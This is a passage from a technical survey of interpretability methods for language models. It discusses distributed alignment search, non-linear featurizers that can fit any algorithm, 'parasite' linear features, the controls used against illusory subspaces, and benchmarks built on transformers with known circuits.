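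Makelov and colleagues have the stronger argument if the question is how the model normally gets its answer. A signal isn't part of that process if it appears only after a patch, in a block that can be left out of the explanation with almost no effect. If the question is instead which directions can control the output, the DAS direction is a valid discovery, though a weak one.

### Featurizers without limits

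DAS restricts the featurizer to a rotation of the activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that if the featurizer can be any invertible function, then a perfect match exists between almost any network and almost any algorithm for the same task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
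- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third assumption can fail in principle because some output layers can't make every token the top choice, but Sutter and colleagues consider this rare in practice.

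The Paris and Tokyo example shows roughly why the theorem holds. Since no two prompts share an activation, a complicated enough function can determine the exact prompt from the activation. It can then put the continent in one feature and the identity of the prompt in the others. Swapping the continent produces the combination "Asia, prompt about Paris". No real prompt produces this combination, so the inverse function can map it to any unused activation vector, including one that makes the model answer "Asia". The featurizer works as a lookup table, so it can succeed whether or not the model represents continents separately.

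According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement between a network and a hypothesis under matching interventions doesn't by itself identify where the network represents each variable. Identifying the location requires an explicit assignment of the variables to separate parts of the network.

The theorem proves only that a suitable function exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They trained invertible neural networks as featurizers and first tested them on a small network that receives four vectors and whose task is to decide whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers agree. With linear features, IIA for the intermediate comparisons dropped sharply in the third layer. With non-linear features, it was close to perfect in all three layers, so it no longer seemed to show which layer holds the variables.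 The most complex featurizers also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights.

The next experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a version of the indirect object task, with the order in which the names appear as the variable. Only the two largest models learn this task, but the non-linear featurizer reached perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer featurizer had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model only began to solve the task around step 3,000. The IIA of linear features came close to perfect only at the end of training and followed the model's accuracy more closely.

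However, for one hypothesis about the small network, that it copies its first input, IIA stayed around 50% even with the non-linear featurizer. Sutter and colleagues think their featurizer was too small. The featurizer learned for the language models also failed to generalise when the training and test sets contained different names.

One response is to allow only linear features. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Some variables in language models need several linear dimensions together. Sutter and colleagues also suggest restricting the featurizer to linear functions when there is reason to think the features are linear, but they know of no principled way to balance a featurizer's complexity against its accuracy. The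 restriction can't help a researcher find out whether a variable is represented linearly, because it assumes the answer.

### Linear features that join unrelated directions

Linearity isn't a complete safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the false hypothesis that the verb's number depends on the subject's gender, so that "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" but "The woman next to the counter" continues with "are". No competent English model works this way. But if one direction in a layer distinguishes men from women and another controls whether the verb is singular or plural, a featurizer can join the two, so that swapping the gender from the sentence about the woman into the sentence about the man produces "are".

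This resembles the case that Makelov and colleagues describe, except that the model does use the direction that controls the verb, and that direction doesn't have to be dormant on ordinary inputs. *Parasite Features* reports that DAS found such combinations in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

A well-designed test would reject the false hypothesis in the gender example. If both prompts are about women, the swap changes nothing and the model still answers "is", although the hypothesis predicts "are". With equal numbers of all four combinations of men and women, the hypothesis would still get an IIA of 75%. MIB discards every prompt on which the model and the hypothesis disagree before any swap. This would reveal the problem, because no prompt about a woman would remain. But this check doesn't help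 when the hypothesis predicts the model's ordinary answers correctly and is wrong only about how the model reaches them.

### What the controls rule out

**Testing on held-out entities and contexts** checks for memorisation. It identified the non-linear featurizers that had learned particular names, and it addresses the complaint about directions trained on one pair of facts. RAVEL has separate splits for entities and prompt templates for the same purpose. These tests don't rule out an unused pathway, because an unused pathway can also generalise. Makelov and colleagues tested their feedforward direction on new names, objects, places and templates, and it still had its effect.

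**Untrained networks** show how much of a score the featurizer can produce by itself. If a featurizer gets 100% on random weights, a score of 100% on the trained model is no evidence that training created the variable. A low score on a completely random network does not rule out an illusory direction. The one in GPT-2 depends on trained attention heads that write and read the name's position, so it would probably disappear if those heads were random too. Randomising only the block under test is a better check for this problem, and doing so showed how little the block's own weights mattered.

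**Comparing with full-vector patching** can reveal that a subspace has an effect its whole component lacks, as in the feedforward block. The comparison works only if the two prompts differ only in the variable, because patching the full vector also transfers every other difference between them. Even with matched prompts, a discrepancy could come from signals that cancel each other, so it is a reason to investigate further.

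Limits on dimension and linearity rule out the lookup tables in the theorem, but not an unused pathway, which needs only a single linear direction. Makelov and colleagues found the same effect with 100-dimensional subspaces, only slightly stronger than with one dimension.

**Isolation tests** detect patches that replace too much, such as one that changes both the continent and the language. A dormant direction can pass them if it affects only the target variable. An unrestricted featurizer can also pass, because the theorem covers any algorithm, including one with separate variables for the continent and the language. A perfect featurizer would therefore leave the other attributes unchanged whenever they should stay the same under the hypothesis.

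Another check is to measure whether patched activations resemble ordinary ones. Patching may produce an unusual combination of values even when each value is normal. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found that patching along a mean difference, SAE reconstruction and a variant of DAS all moved activations away from their natural distribution. In a 7-billion-parameter model, an extra training loss made the DAS patches more natural without reducing their accuracy.

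Unnatural activations aren't always a problem, though. In the copying network, swapping the correct unit gives $(1, 0, 5)$, which no input produces either. The same paper treats a departure from natural activations as harmless if it has no effect on later computation, and as harmful if it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour that the test doesn't measure. Which of these matters depends on the claim being made. Distance from natural activations is a useful warning, but it isn't conclusive on its own.

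The most direct check is to trace which components write to the direction and which read from it. This takes more work than the other controls and requires some knowledge of the circuit. Makelov and colleagues also recommend running DAS in the residual stream, which everything written at a token position has to pass through. RAVEL patches the residual stream, as does MIB on every task except indirect object identification, so most of the results on layers and featurizers avoid the specific problem with feedforward blocks. Those results may still be vulnerable to the kind of combination that *Parasite Features* describes.

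### Testing the metrics on models with known circuits

None of these controls can show how often a metric picks the wrong site, because nobody knows the right site in an ordinary language model. Researchers can measure this by building models in which they know the right site. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits. They were trained with a stricter form of a method that uses interchange interventions to make a network follow a chosen algorithm.

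To compare the metrics, a researcher could train a transformer to hold the carry digit in a chosen subspace at a chosen layer, while preventing other subspaces from encoding it. They would then run the same featurizers at every site and rank the sites by IIA, logit-difference recovery, KL divergence and the Disentangle score. The best metric would most often rank the true site first. Unused feedforward blocks between the layer that writes the carry and the layer that reads it would be good decoys, since a metric that ranked them highly would be picking out dormant pathways. The researcher could also compare the learned subspace with the true one, to catch methods that find the right layer but the wrong direction.

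*InterpBench* compared methods for finding circuits and didn't run this test. In its comparison, ACDC did substantially better than subnetwork probing and about as well as a gradient-based method. It proposes models with known subspaces as future work, for evaluating DAS and SAEs. The small networks by Geiger and colleagues and by Makelov and colleagues have known answers for causal variables, but they are demonstrations with two or three hidden units and can't show how often each metric would go wrong in a transformer.

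A benchmark of this kind would need to create the right answer carefully. If its networks are trained to give the predicted output after interchange interventions, IIA has an advantage, because it measures almost the same thing. Setting some of the weights by hand would avoid this. The models might also differ from ordinary ones by keeping each variable in one place, with no backup copies. *InterpBench* argues that a method that fails on its models won't work on state-of-the-art ones. Success on *InterpBench*'s models is weaker evidence, since an ordinary language model may spread a variable over several sites.
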